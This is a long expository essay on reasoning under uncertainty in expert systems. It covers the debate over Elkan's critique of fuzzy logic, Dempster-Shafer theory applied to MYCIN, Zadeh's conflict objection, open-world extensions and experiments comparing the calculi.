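According to Dubois and colleagues, no author in the field had seriously proposed the fourth assumption in the strong form the proof requires, apart from a few mistakes among more than 10,000 papers. Later writers mostly agreed. In *On Elkan's theorems* (2007), Bělohlávek and Klir gave much simpler proofs and used them to argue that Elkan's claims about fuzzy logic were unwarranted. A review of *Elkan's theoretical argument, reconsidered* (2001) called the result "almost obvious" if fuzzy logic must have the same equivalences as classical logic.

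Elkan answered that the equivalence was a natural one to use, perhaps without noticing, when a builder turns a collection of fuzzy rules into a more compact form. Somebody who gives up the excluded middle must also give up many equivalences that don't obviously resemble it. He noted that the collapse happens even with the equivalences of intuitionistic logic, a well-studied system that also lacks the excluded middle. (Ruspini replied that intuitionistic logic keeps a doubly negated form of the law, and defines "not" differently.)

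The respondents were right about the collapse. Elkan accepted that it disappears if the only equivalences allowed are those that follow from Zadeh's three functions, so the theorem doesn't show that fuzzy logic is inconsistent. But his practical warning still holds, because two ways of writing what looks like the same rule can differ in truth value by as much as one half. For example, if A is completely false and B is half true, the first form gives 1 and the second gives 1/2. A builder who simplifies a fuzzy rule base using ordinary logic may therefore change its results.

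How often this happens depends on what builders rewrite. Elkan pointed to a reply from Hamid Berenji of NASA's Ames Research Center, who described how engineers merge the chain "if A, then if B then C" into the single rule "if A and B, then C". This is safe if each rule means "not the condition, or the conclusion", because both forms then have a truth value equal to the largest of 1 − *a*, 1 − *b* and *c*. Many other familiar laws also hold, and Ruspini lists about ten. Elkan also claimed that long chains of inference could lead to inconsistent conclusions, but he did not explain why, which the Edinburgh notes count as a gap in his argument.

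### Melons, evidence and "and"

Elkan's second argument did not rely on the theorem. Suppose a watermelon is defined, within some group of melons, as one that is red inside and green outside. For one melon, the evidence that it is red inside has strength 0.5, and the evidence that it is green outside, 0.8. Fuzzy logic gives "watermelon" the smaller number, 0.5. Elkan thought the number should be higher because, in this context, the two signs support each other.

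Dubois and colleagues replied that probability theory would not give a higher number either, since two things are never more likely to be true together than the less likely one is alone. Oscar Garcia, a computer scientist at George Washington University, suggested that the example confuses two kinds of rule. If both features are required, the weaker one limits the conclusion, but if each is separate evidence for a watermelon, the builder should write two rules, which MYCIN's function for supporting rules would combine to give 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9. Ronald Yager of Iona College proposed using fuzzy operators called uninorms, under which two high degrees raise each other and two low ones lower each other.

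Elkan's example fails as he stated it, but the replies support the principle behind it. The builder has to know how the two signs are related before choosing a function, and the degrees 0.5 and 0.8 don't contain that information. The two burglar alarms with their shared power supply raised the same problem for certainty factors.

### The search for a working fuzzy expert system

Elkan searched two databases of more than 1.3 million papers published since 1988 and found no report of an expert system in actual use that relied mainly on fuzzy logic to reason under uncertainty. The first version of *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (Elkan 1993) had said more cautiously that there were "few if any published reports" of such systems. At a 1992 conference on fuzzy systems, every system in actual use was a controller. At a 1993 conference on applications of AI, three of the 16 working systems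 used fuzzy logic, but only to grade their inputs, and they drew their conclusions by other methods. This suggests that fuzzy logic is not a good general method for uncertain reasoning, since builders of expert systems would presumably have been using it if it were.

Zadeh found this surprising and said there were many examples. Together, Zadeh and Dubois and his colleagues named seven systems, and Elkan looked up what had happened to each.

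| System | What Elkan found |
| --- | --- |
| CADIAG-2, for medical diagnosis | in clinical trials |
| OPAL, for scheduling factory jobs | under development |
| TAIGER | no claim that anyone had put it to use |
| RUM | a tool for building systems, with one published prototype |
| MILORD | an engine without knowledge of its own; later versions used a finite set of truth values |
| FRIL | a programming language |
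| a securities trading system | tested only |

CADIAG-2 is the strongest counterexample. K. P. Adlassnig and colleagues began publishing on it in the early 1980s, and Zadeh called it a well-known, large-scale diagnostic system. Elkan thought the work impressive and added that medical expert systems are especially hard to put into practice. The Edinburgh notes list CADIAG-2 among the systems he had overlooked in 1993, but leave open whether it chains its rules together. If it doesn't, it isn't evidence against his view that fuzzy logic fails in long chains of inference.

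CADIAG-2 shows that a serious fuzzy expert system could be built, but it doesn't refute Elkan's narrower claim, because a clinical trial is not routine use. Routine use is a hard standard, and certainty factors would have failed it in their best-known program, since physicians never used MYCIN routinely either. A survey of published papers can also miss commercial systems. Vadiee and Jamshidi of the University of New Mexico replied that companies kept most real applications out of view. Their own example was a system that had reportedly kept Tokyo's Nikkei average rising, but their source was unpublished course notes, and Elkan found the example hard to believe. The survey is fair evidence that fuzzy expert systems were rare in the early 1990s, but it can't show why.

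### Why the controllers worked

Nguyen and colleagues report that Zadeh had expected fuzzy logic to be widely used in the human sciences, such as philosophy and linguistics, and that its success in control was a surprise. Elkan thought that the typical fuzzy controller succeeded for reasons that had little to do with fuzzy logic:

- It has fewer than 100 rules, and often fewer than 20.
- No rule uses another rule's conclusion, so there are no chains.
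- The rules connect sensor readings directly to settings of the machine, without a model of why the connection holds.
- Engineers or learning programs adjust the numbers repeatedly until the machine behaves well.

These features make it easy to trace a fault to its source. If the fan is too noisy at 24 degrees, the builder can lower the first rule's speed from 80 to 70 per cent, which immediately cuts the output from 56 to 50, and the next reading shows whether the change helped. In a chain of rules, the same adjustment might alter conclusions several steps away. Trial and error can also correct for a poor choice of operators. A builder who multiplied the degrees instead of taking the smaller one would get slightly different speeds and could tune them to suit. Elkan therefore expected other rule-based methods with adjustable numbers to work as well, and said that at least one had already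 been used in a controller.

E. H. Mamdani, who pioneered fuzzy control in the 1970s, denied that there was a paradox to explain. He argued that industrial success doesn't test the theory that inspired it, just as the success of logic circuits doesn't prove that Boole was right about the laws of thought. Elkan agreed with this argument. Francis Jeffry Pelletier, a logician at the University of Alberta, thought that devices such as fuzzy logic cameras used none of the logic that philosophers criticised. He added that once fuzzy logic includes "for all" and "there exists", no set of axioms that a program could work with generates all its valid formulas. In his view, a logic with a finite number of truth values could do everything engineers needed.

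Berenji and Yager disputed one of Elkan's points, arguing that the number of rules is small because each vague term covers a wide range of readings and the controller blends neighbouring rules. They are at least partly right, since the fan's two rules handle every combination of temperature and humidity. Elkan accepted that blending was an important advantage but noted that it works only between neighbouring rules. A controller that divides each input into five vague terms and has a rule for every combination needs 25 rules for two inputs and 15,625 for six. According to the Edinburgh notes, Elkan also gave too little detail about non-fuzzy controllers to show that the fuzzy operators were unnecessary.

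In *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*, Serchuk rejects the argument altogether because he considers the distinction between controllers and expert systems unfounded. Some of the 1994 replies support him. Berenji described controllers with several layers, in which the result of one layer guides the next, including one for a helicopter and one for a mobile robot. So neither size nor a lack of chained inference cleanly separates controllers from expert systems.

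Zadeh himself supplied a better basis for the distinction. He wrote that a controller mainly has to handle imprecise terms, whereas an expert system has to handle both imprecision and uncertainty. The fan controller receives a temperature reading, but MYCIN had to infer which organism was present before anyone had identified it, and grading the words in its rules would not have settled that. Zadeh conceded that fuzzy logic solved only some of the problems of uncertain rules. It lets an expert say "very likely" instead of 0.9, but combining two such rules still requires assumptions about independence, and the result may be too vague to be useful. Serchuk also holds that refuting Elkan isn't enough, and that supporters of fuzzy logic must still show why it is the right model of vagueness or uncertainty.

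### "Adequate" doses in MYCIN

MYCIN's builders encountered vague terms. One of the program's questions was whether the dose of an earlier drug had been "adequate", and the rules depended on the physician and the rule's author meaning the same thing by the word. The team asked rule authors to anticipate such ambiguities and write an explanation that the program would print if the physician typed a question mark. The physician could also attach a certainty factor to an answer, as in "Yes (0.7)".

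A fuzzy version would have stored one curve for the author's understanding of "adequate" and another for the physician's, and compared them. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* calls this "an unnecessary layer of detail" for the precision the team wanted or thought the information justified. The rounding experiment supports this view, since much cruder numbers hardly changed MYCIN's prescriptions. But a physician who typed 0.7 might have meant that the dose was somewhat low, or that she wasn't sure what the patient had been given, and the program treated both the same way.

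*From Fuzzy Logic to Expert Systems* observes that MYCIN's rules of thumb turned out to closely resemble fuzzy set theory, although its designers had not started from that theory.

### Vague terms and missing terms

Graded terms improve the diagnosis of the car with weak headlights. If the engine does not turn over and the lights are dim to degree 0.5, the garage's original rules force a choice between the battery and the starter motor, and a tiny difference in brightness can reverse the answer. With degrees of truth, the program gives each diagnosis 0.5, so the mechanic knows to check both.

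Fuzzy logic does not help with the car that has a blocked fuel line. It is true to degree 1 that the engine turns over and that the tank is not empty, so the program wrongly diagnoses an ignition fault, also to degree 1. A degree of truth falls when an observation lies near the boundary of a term, and neither of these observations does.

Vadiee and Jamshidi claimed that fuzzy rule bases avoid the brittleness caused by missing knowledge, because they interpolate between their rules. This is true of some gaps. If a builder writes rules for cold and hot rooms but forgets mild ones, a fuzzy program with overlapping terms still gives an intermediate answer, while a program with sharp terms would give none. But the interpolated answer may be wrong. In one of Zadeh's examples, the output is small for a small input, large for a medium input, and small for a large input. Without the middle rule, interpolating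 between the other two would give "small" where the correct answer is "large".

Interpolation also needs a scale on which the unforeseen case lies between the foreseen ones. Combining graded terms can produce new ones, so the fan's builder could define "muggy" as "warm and humid" without adding a sensor. Zadeh argued that any theory can be made fuzzy by replacing its sharp sets with graded ones, but that changes the boundaries of the theory's terms without adding new terms. Christian Freksa of the University of Hamburg, who was sympathetic to fuzzy logic, made a similar point in the 1994 debate. He wrote that people's concepts develop in an open world, while formal concepts mostly stay fixed in closed ones, so he was not surprised that fuzzy logic had succeeded mainly in well-defined domains such as control.

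The fan's domain is closed only while nothing unusual happens in the room. If a pan catches fire in a steamy kitchen, the temperature and humidity are both high, the first rule applies to degree 1, and the controller runs the fan at 80 per cent, which feeds the fire. Adjusting the membership functions for "warm" and "humid" would not make the controller respond to smoke. The builder would have to install a smoke detector and write a rule for it.

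## Dempster-Shafer theory and answers that are not on the list

The fan controller could not respond to the fire until its builder gave it a term for smoke. Dempster-Shafer theory deals instead with a program's list of possible answers. It lets a program assign belief to a group of answers without choosing among them. One version also lets the program assign belief to the possibility that the answer is not on the list. The statistician Arthur Dempster worked out the mathematics in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer developed it into a general theory in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976).

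### Mass, belief and plausibility

Dempster-Shafer theory starts from a frame of discernment, a list of possible answers to a question, and assumes that exactly one of them is true. Denœux (2021) stresses in *Uncertainty Analysis using Belief Functions* that somebody constructs this list from what they know at the time, so a frame for a person's state of health might contain only the diseases known then.

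*The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, Gordon and Shortliffe's chapter in the 1984 book on MYCIN, uses the example of a patient with jaundice. Without one of the chapter's four diseases, the frame is {hepatitis, cirrhosis, gallstones}. Hepatitis and cirrhosis affect the liver itself, while gallstones block the bile outside it.

Each piece of evidence distributes a total of 1 over sets of answers. The share that goes to a set is its mass, the belief committed to that set and to no smaller set within it. Suppose a finding supports liver disease to degree 0.6 but doesn't favour hepatitis over cirrhosis. The set {hepatitis, cirrhosis} then has a mass of 0.6, and the remaining 0.4 goes to the whole frame, where it favours no answer. If 0.6 were instead the probability of liver disease, gallstones would have a probability of 0.4. MYCIN's physicians had rejected the same step when they refused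 to treat evidence for streptococcus as evidence against it.

Two numbers summarise how a set of answers stands:

- Its belief is the total mass of all the sets that lie wholly inside it.
- Its plausibility is the total mass of all the sets that overlap it, which equals 1 minus the belief in the remaining answers.

After this finding, "hepatitis or cirrhosis" has belief 0.6 and plausibility 1, hepatitis alone has belief 0 and plausibility 1, and gallstones have belief 0 and plausibility 0.4.

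Denœux uses a murder with three suspects, Peter, John and Mary, to show where a mass might come from. A short-sighted witness, who is drunk 20 per cent of the time, reports only that he saw a man. If he was sober, the murderer is Peter or John. If he was drunk, his testimony is worthless. The set {Peter, John} therefore has a mass of 0.8 and the whole frame has 0.2. These are ordinary probabilities about what the evidence means, not about who committed the murder.

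Smets (2000), in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, considers a witness with a reliability of 0.7 who reports that a killer is male. If male and female killers were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the killer is male is 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85, whereas the belief is 0.7. The extra 0.15 comes from treating the killer as someone drawn at random from a population, which Smets thinks a court should not do.

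### Ignorance and an even split

Before the physician has examined the jaundiced patient, the theory gives the whole frame a mass of 1. A program that uses probabilities might instead give each disease a probability of one third.

| Statement | Probability under an even split | Belief and plausibility with no evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| hepatitis | 1/3 | 0 and 1 |
| gallstones | 1/3 | 0 and 1 |
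| hepatitis or cirrhosis | 2/3 | 0 and 1 |

The even split makes a liver disease twice as likely as gallstones, although nobody has examined the patient. It also depends on how the builder divided the list. If "liver disease" were a single entry, its probability would be 1/2. Belief and plausibility are the same either way. They can also distinguish this patient from one whose thorough tests left the three diseases equally likely. For that patient, each disease would have a mass, belief and plausibility of one third.

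Smets defends a belief of 0 with a puzzle about three sheets of paper, A, B and C. Each carries an unknown statement, and exactly one statement is true. By symmetry, we should believe all three equally, but we also have no reason to believe C more or less than "A or B". No probabilities satisfy both conditions, but a belief of 0 in A, B, C and "A or B" does.

A physician who has to choose a treatment still needs probabilities. Smets accepts this and uses separate levels for holding beliefs and making decisions. The usual conversion divides each mass equally among the answers in its set, which again gives one third each. *Open World Dempster-Shafer Theory/The Transferable Belief Model with Intervals* (Skau, Bowers and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Los Alamos National Laboratory, shows how much the result depends on the list of answers. With no evidence, rain has a betting probability of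 1 if it is the only listed weather and 0.5 if the list also includes snow. So the difference between ignorance and even odds can help a program decide whether to order another test, but it disappears once the program has to choose an answer.

### Dempster's rule

Dempster's rule combines two pieces of evidence by pairing each set from one with each set from the other, multiplying their masses, and assigning the product to the set of answers they share. If a further finding counts against hepatitis to degree 0.7, it puts a mass of 0.7 on {cirrhosis, gallstones} and 0.3 on the whole frame.

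| | {cirrhosis, gallstones}: 0.7 | whole frame: 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| {hepatitis, cirrhosis}: 0.6 | {cirrhosis}: 0.42 | {hepatitis, cirrhosis}: 0.18 |
| whole frame: 0.4 | {cirrhosis, gallstones}: 0.28 | whole frame: 0.12 |

Neither finding singles out cirrhosis, but together they give it a belief of 0.42. Gordon and Shortliffe thought experts narrow down possibilities in this way and considered this the theory's main advantage over earlier methods.

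Now a laboratory result supports hepatitis to degree 0.8. Hepatitis has nothing in common with {cirrhosis} or with {cirrhosis, gallstones}, so 0.8 × 0.42 and 0.8 × 0.28, or 0.56 in total, falls on the empty set. Dempster's rule discards this amount and divides everything else by the remaining 0.44, a step called normalising. In general, if K is the total product for pairs with nothing in common,

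mass of A = (sum of *m*₁(X) × *m*₂(Y) over all pairs whose common part is A) / (1 − K).

| Disease | Belief and plausibility after two findings | After three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| hepatitis | 0 and 0.30 | 0.55 and 0.68 |
| cirrhosis | 0.42 and 1 | 0.19 and 0.45 |
| gallstones | 0 and 0.40 | 0 and 0.18 |

The order of the findings does not affect the result of Dempster's rule. Denœux explains that the rule assumes the pieces of evidence are independent and both sources are reliable. Shafer offered no conclusive argument for it, saying only that it seemed to reflect how people pool evidence.

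### A proposal for MYCIN

Gordon and Shortliffe wanted to replace MYCIN's combining function with Dempster's rule and leave the rules as they were. A rule that supports an organism with a certainty factor of 0.4 becomes a mass of 0.4 on that organism and 0.6 on the whole frame. A rule that counts against an organism puts its mass on the set of all the others. Two rules that support *Pseudomonas* with 0.4 and 0.7 then give 0.82, as in MYCIN.

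The methods differ when rules disagree. If one rule supports *Pseudomonas* at 0.4 and another counts against it at 0.8, MYCIN's revised function gives −0.67, while Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.12 for and 0.71 against. If both rules have a strength of 0.8, MYCIN gives 0, the same as for no evidence. Dempster's rule gives 0.44 to each side, so the physician can see that the evidence is contradictory rather than absent. Under Dempster's rule, evidence for one organism also lowers belief in its rivals, which didn't happen in MYCIN.

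The larger benefit would have come from assigning belief to groups of organisms. Some findings point to the *Enterobacteriaceae*, a family of gram-negative rods, without favouring any member. MYCIN's rules listed individual gram-negative organisms with different certainty factors, which Gordon and Shortliffe admit were based "more on guesswork than on solid data". Physicians often choose treatment at the level of the family, so a single mass on the family would have reflected the evidence better and often been enough.

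However, the proposal didn't include this. The efficient procedure that Gordon and Shortliffe adapted works only when each rule gives evidence for or against a single organism. They expected the computation to grow exponentially if they reorganised the rules around families. They had not implemented even the simple version when the book appeared, and by then the team had retired MYCIN.

The chapter ends by combining eight rules about three organisms, which gives a belief of 0.70 in *Streptococcus*, 0.16 in *Staphylococcus* and 0.02 in *Pseudomonas*. Gordon and Shortliffe note that this implicitly assumes the patient is infected with one of the three. The final figures don't show that normalising removed about 74 per cent of the mass.

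### A rule as mass on "not A, or B"

Gordon and Shortliffe treated a rule as evidence about its conclusion once the program had established its conditions. The theory can also represent the rule itself. Wilson (2013) describes the standard way to do this in *Rules, Belief Functions and Default Logic*. The rule "if A then B" with strength 0.8 is encoded by putting a mass of 0.8 on "not A, or B" and 0.2 on a statement that is always true. If the program learns A, the 0.8 moves to B.

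Wilson justifies this by reading the 0.8 as the probability that a hidden condition holds, one too complicated for the expert to spell out. The rule has no exceptions when the condition holds and gives no information when it does not. Two rules in a chain, with strengths 0.8 and 0.9, therefore support the final conclusion to degree 0.72, provided that their hidden conditions are independent. MYCIN's chain function gives the same product. The independence assumption failed for the two burglar alarms with a shared power supply, and Wilson says a builder who knows of such a connection should include it.

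Pearl objected to how this encoding handles separate cases. Suppose a drug works with strength 0.8 for patients under 60 and 0.9 for older patients. Pearl argued that belief in the drug should lie between 0.8 and 0.9 for a patient of unknown age, since every patient is in one of the two groups, but the theory gives 0.72. Wilson replied that belief here is the probability that we know the drug works, and that without the patient's age we know this only when both hidden conditions hold. This is consistent, but a physician who read 0.72 as the chance of success would be misled.

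A rule written as "not A, or B" also works backwards, from "not B" to "not A". Given the reasonable rule that men don't usually have long beards, a program will infer that a person with a long beard is probably not a man. Wilson suggests a version that runs only from condition to conclusion, as MYCIN's rules did. Neither version fixes Holmes's problem with the earthquake. If a radio report makes the earthquake certain, the rules from earthquake to alarm (0.95) and from alarm to burglary (0.99) still give a belief of 0.94 in a burglary.

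### The cost of all the subsets

A frame with *n* answers has 2ⁿ subsets, which is 1,024 for ten organisms and more than a billion for 30. If a patient can have several diseases at once, the answers are no longer mutually exclusive, and the builder may have to make every combination of diseases a separate answer. Gordon and Shortliffe called the implications "harrowing" for the roughly 600 diseases in INTERNIST, because the frame would have 2⁶⁰⁰ members and 2 to the power 2⁶⁰⁰ subsets. They preferred to divide the diseases into small groups of competing diagnoses and treat each group as a frame.

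Denœux thinks the exponential growth in computation rarely prevents anyone from using the theory. Most pieces of evidence put mass on only a few sets. A program that needs only the most plausible answer can multiply the plausibilities of single answers and skip the subsets. It can also merge the sets with the smallest masses. Wilson adds a method in which the program repeatedly decides at random which rules' hidden conditions hold and counts how often the conclusion follows. The amount of computation was therefore a serious obstacle to the plan for MYCIN's families in 1984, but it is a weak objection to the theory now.

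### Zadeh's two doctors

Lotfi Zadeh reviewed Shafer's book in 1984 in the magazine of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, focusing on the normalising step. He compared it to a defence minister who asks experts where a submarine is in the country's waters and ignores those who believe there is none. If eight of ten experts believe there is none and the other two name the same bay, the minister concludes that the submarine is certainly in that bay.

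In Zadeh's best-known example, one doctor assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, while another assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour.

| | concussion: 0.99 | tumour: 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| meningitis: 0.99 | nothing in common: 0.9801 | nothing in common: 0.0099 |
| tumour: 0.01 | nothing in common: 0.0099 | tumour: 0.0001 |

The rule discards 0.9999 and divides the remaining 0.0001 by itself, so the combined belief in a tumour is 1, although each doctor thought it very unlikely.

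Skau and colleagues point out that simple Bayesian programs can behave the same way. If the three diseases start with equal probabilities and the doctors' opinions are independent, multiplying the probabilities also makes the tumour certain, because each doctor gave the other's diagnosis a probability of exactly 0. If both doctors are right to rule out the other's diagnosis, only the tumour is left. The arithmetic is correct, and the replies to Zadeh mostly reject the assumptions behind it.

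The most persuasive reply is that at least one doctor is probably wrong. A program can allow for this by discounting, which multiplies a source's masses by its reliability and assigns the rest to the whole frame. If each doctor is 99 per cent reliable, the belief in a tumour falls from 1 to 0.015, and meningitis and concussion get 0.49 each. Such a small doubt changes the answer completely, so the original result was never safe to act on. Skau and colleagues, who retell the example with weather forecasters, think discounting reduces the problem but does not fully resolve it.

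Another reply is that the frame is wrong, since a patient can have meningitis and concussion together. Denœux also describes an alternative rule for combining evidence, by Didier Dubois and Henri Prade, that assigns the mass of a contradictory pair of sets to their union. Here "meningitis or concussion" gets 0.9801 and the tumour on its own only 0.0001. That is a sensible summary of the disagreement, though the order of combination can affect the result when there are more than two sources.

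Shafer's book had already discussed heavy conflict. In a passage quoted in *Sherlock Holmes Doesn't Play Dice* (Fioretti, 2025), he wrote that the wish to avoid it "will incline us towards enlarging or loosening our frame". He also defined a weight of conflict, −log(1 − K), which grows without limit as the contradiction becomes total. A program could print this number beside its conclusions, and in Zadeh's example it would be very high. Zadeh's criticism therefore applies to a program that normalises and reports only the result.

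### Smets and the empty set

Philippe Smets went further, and his transferable belief model offers the strongest case for a calculus that can cope with an open world. The model doesn't normalise, so the mass of contradictory pairs stays on the empty set, which contains none of the listed answers. In Zadeh's example, the tumour keeps its 0.0001 and the empty set has 0.9999.

The name comes from how mass moves when evidence arrives. If testimony gives "Phil or Tom" a mass of 0.7 and the police then clear Phil, the 0.7 transfers to Tom. If they also clear Tom, Dempster's rule would spread the 0.7 over the other suspects, while Smets leaves it on the empty set.

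Smets (1990) examined how open-world and closed-world assumptions affect this kind of updating. In 2000 he wrote that mass on the empty set can arise because the frame lacks the true answer or because the sources contradict one another, but he developed only the second explanation in that text. He also complained that the label "Dempster-Shafer" covers several different models, and that most errors in the field come from applying Dempster's rules without checking whether they suit the model.

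If the frame lacks the true answer, the mass on the empty set is more informative than any score so far. Certainty factors, fuzzy degrees and ordinary probabilities can only express uncertainty among the listed answers, while Smets's program can assign nearly all its belief to none of them being right. But a physician who must treat one of the three listed diseases needs betting probabilities that add up to 1. Rescaling the 0.0001 gives the tumour a probability of 1 again, so the mass on the empty set is useful only if somebody acts on it before the program chooses a disease.

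### Conflict as a signal to look further

Guido Fioretti, who works on management at the University of Bologna, builds on the open-world explanation. For him, the mass on the whole frame represents suspended judgement, and the mass on the empty set represents the fear that something nobody has imagined may happen. The more the evidence conflicts, the more the decision-maker should doubt the current list. When the mass on the empty set passes some threshold, people start to invent new hypotheses. He suggests that Sherlock Holmes has a much lower threshold than Dr Watson. He concedes that estimates of the threshold exist only for specific experiments and that unknown factors probably affect them.

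In Fioretti's illustration, a user asks a large language model what happens to somebody who eats passion fruit seeds. The answers range from "nothing" to a visit from the ghost of a dead lover, and one of them, that the person will feel very happy, might be either a hallucination or a surprising truth. The user judges how reliable each answer is and which ones contradict each other, and turns these judgements into masses. The language model supplies the new possibilities and the user judges them, so Dempster-Shafer theory only does the weighing.

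In an April 2025 report, Skau and colleagues instead forbid mass on the empty set and let a source commit mass to "anything but these", a set that includes answers nobody has thought of. In their version of Zadeh's example, Alice is certain that it won't hail and puts 0.9 on no snow. Bob is certain that it won't rain and also puts 0.9 on no snow. The combination puts 0.99 on "none of rain, snow and hail". Nobody listed sleet, but the program can still give it a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1.

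This is neater than the empty set because the mass now has a meaning that a source intended. A builder can also extend the list later, say with sleet, without starting again. However, the forecasters are now making a different claim. Alice originally predicted rain, and here she only rules things out. If Zadeh's doctors spoke this way, the combination would put 0.9999 on a disease that neither had named, which would be badly wrong if the patient had meningitis and the doctor who diagnosed concussion was mistaken. The method depends on whether an expert has recognised a disease or only eliminated the alternatives, so the builder must ask.

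### When conflict misleads

Denœux explains normalising with a second clue in his murder story. A blond hair is found at the scene, and there is a 60 per cent chance that the room had been cleaned beforehand, in which case the hair is the murderer's. Suppose Mary is the only blond suspect. The sober witness's evidence assigns 0.8 to Peter or John and the hair evidence assigns 0.6 to Mary, so 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 goes to the empty set.

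Denœux treats this as proof that the witness was drunk or the room was dirty. But a blond man who isn't among the suspects would fit both clues even if the witness was sober and the room clean. The number is 0.48 in both cases, so a detective would have to check the witness and the cleaning, or search for a blond man, to tell them apart. Similarly, Zadeh's 0.9999 may come from a careless doctor, a patient with two conditions, or a fourth disease.

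Conflict also accumulates in ordinary cases. Under Smets's rule, mass that reaches the empty set stays there, because the empty set has nothing in common with any other set. If each new finding contradicts only 5 per cent of the remaining mass, 64 per cent will be on the empty set after 20 findings. A long consultation about a listed disease could therefore end with a strong warning, much as MYCIN's weak rules added up to near certainty. Fioretti expects the mass on the empty set to shrink to zero by the end of a good detective story, but that requires the detective to revise the frame or reject a source.

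A missing answer can also produce no conflict. If an unlisted disease damages the liver and causes the usual signs of hepatitis, two findings that each support hepatitis to degree 0.7 give it a belief of 0.91 and leave the mass on the empty set at 0. The same problem arises with the patient who has only a cough. The cholera patient would not have triggered a warning either, because the listed facts all agreed.

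The empty set also gives no information about the missing answer. A physician who learns that 0.9999 of the belief lies outside the frame does not learn which disease to suspect, what test to order or which drug to avoid. The empty set could not help the garage's program distinguish the blocked fuel line from the dead ignition coil either, because the two cars have the same description.

### "Other" as a hypothesis

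The builder of a Bayesian system can add "other" to the list of answers and treat it like any disease. The builder must then estimate its prior probability and, for each sign, the probability that a patient with an unlisted disease would have that sign. Suppose the clinic that listed diseases A and B gives each a prior of 49 per cent and "other" 2 per cent. A stiff neck occurs in one in 1,000 patients with A or B. If the builder estimates that 20 per cent of patients with other diseases have a stiff neck, the likelihood ratio is 200, and a stiff neck alone raises "other" from 2 to 80 per cent. Smets's model would not have given this warning, because nothing contradicted the stiff neck.

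The result depended heavily on the estimate of 20 per cent. If the builder had written 2 per cent, the same sign would have raised "other" to only 29 per cent. The clinic can use its records to count cases of diseases that doctors know but the builder left out. It can't do this for diseases nobody has identified, so the builder has to guess how they behave.

The answer "other" also does not help the patient with only a cough. If the builder makes each of the four combinations of cough and rash equally likely under "other", that patient's signs lower the probability of "other" from 2 to 1.4 per cent.

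Fioretti rejects such a catch-all as "easy but illusory" because it moves disturbing clues out of sight. He has a point if nobody examines the cases that end up there, but his own empty set has no more content than "other" does. They differ mainly in that the builder sets the number for "other" in advance, whereas the number for the empty set comes from disagreements among the findings. The builder's number takes more work, but it can be checked against past cases and a careless witness can't inflate it.

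Dempster-Shafer theory also allows "other" in the frame, without requiring likelihoods for it. If we add an unnamed fourth organism to Gordon and Shortliffe's example and keep the same eight rules, belief in *Streptococcus* falls from 0.70 to 0.47. The unnamed organism has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.34. Much of the original belief in *Streptococcus* came from rules against the other two organisms, which supported it only because the frame contained no fourth possibility.

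This version also separates two problems that Smets's empty set combines. Evidence against every listed organism now goes to "other", while evidence for two different organisms still produces a contradiction. This makes it a better warning, and I think the best that any of these calculi offers, but it would still miss an unlisted organism that resembles *Streptococcus*.

### Unknown objects of known kinds

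Adding "other" allows for one unnamed answer, but some problems involve an unknown number of things. Open-universe probability models assign probabilities to how many objects exist and to what properties they have. Brian Milch, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced BLOG, a programming language for such models, in 2005. These models remove the restriction that Reiter called domain closure, so a school's program could infer that there is a fifth teacher whom nobody entered in the database.

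Suppose, for example, that a laboratory sends two reports on bacteria from one patient, and each report describes an organism picked at random from those present. Before the reports arrive, the patient has a 70 per cent chance of having one organism and a 30 per cent chance of having two. Organisms grow in chains or clusters equally often, and the laboratory gets the pattern wrong 5 per cent of the time. One report describes chains and the other describes clusters.

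1. If there is one organism, the reports differ only when exactly one is wrong, which has probability 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095.
2. If there are two, half the time both reports describe the same one, and they differ with probability 0.095. The other half of the time they describe different organisms and differ with probability 0.5. The average is 0.2975.
3. The probability of two organisms is therefore 0.3 × 0.2975 / (0.3 × 0.2975 + 0.7 × 0.095), or 57 per cent.

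The program has inferred an object that no one reported directly, and it can then estimate how that organism grows. MYCIN could create ORGANISM-2 only if the physician entered it. Unlike the empty set, the new object has properties a physician can test for, and the model weighs it against the possibility of a laboratory error.

The inference works because the builder already described what organisms are, how they grow and how laboratories report them. An open-universe version of the garage's program could infer that a car has a second fuel tank if its model included fuel tanks as a kind of object, but it could not infer a fuel line, because the builder never described one.

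## Experiments that compared the methods

In the 1980s many researchers thought the choice of calculus mattered little because programs would give the same advice with any of them. Wise and Henrion (2013), in *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, a paper from the mid-1980s, called this a common perception but could find no experiment that tested it. Heckerman recalled that somebody made the same claim, at least about large practical systems, at each of the first three workshops on uncertainty in artificial intelligence. MYCIN's rounding experiment seemed to support the claim, but it changed only the numbers, not the functions that combined them. Testing the claim requires giving different calculi the same knowledge and comparing the results.

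### Scoring the methods against probability

Certainty factors, fuzzy degrees and Dempster-Shafer beliefs measure different things, so their values can't be compared directly. Wise and Henrion proposed a procedure for comparing the methods indirectly.

1. Write the rules as conditional probabilities. These usually leave many combinations of facts without a probability, so choose the complete distribution with the highest entropy, which assumes as little as possible beyond the rules.
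2. Enter the facts of a case and revise the distribution as little as those facts allow. The result supplies the reference answers.
3. Translate the same rules and facts into the numbers of another calculus and let it draw its conclusions.
4. Translate those conclusions back into probabilities and measure how far they lie from the reference answers.

One experiment compared the methods on nine published rules for diagnosing four types of nuclear reactor accident. The researchers rescaled the errors so that 1 was a perfect score, 0 was as good as random guessing and −1 was the worst possible. In the test whose results they published, a method that treated all statements as independent scored 0.70 on the intermediate conclusions, MYCIN's functions 0.09, Dempster-Shafer theory −0.14 and fuzzy logic −0.37. On the final diagnoses, MYCIN's functions and fuzzy logic both scored 0.23. Both treated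 the evidence as stronger than it was, fuzzy logic more so.

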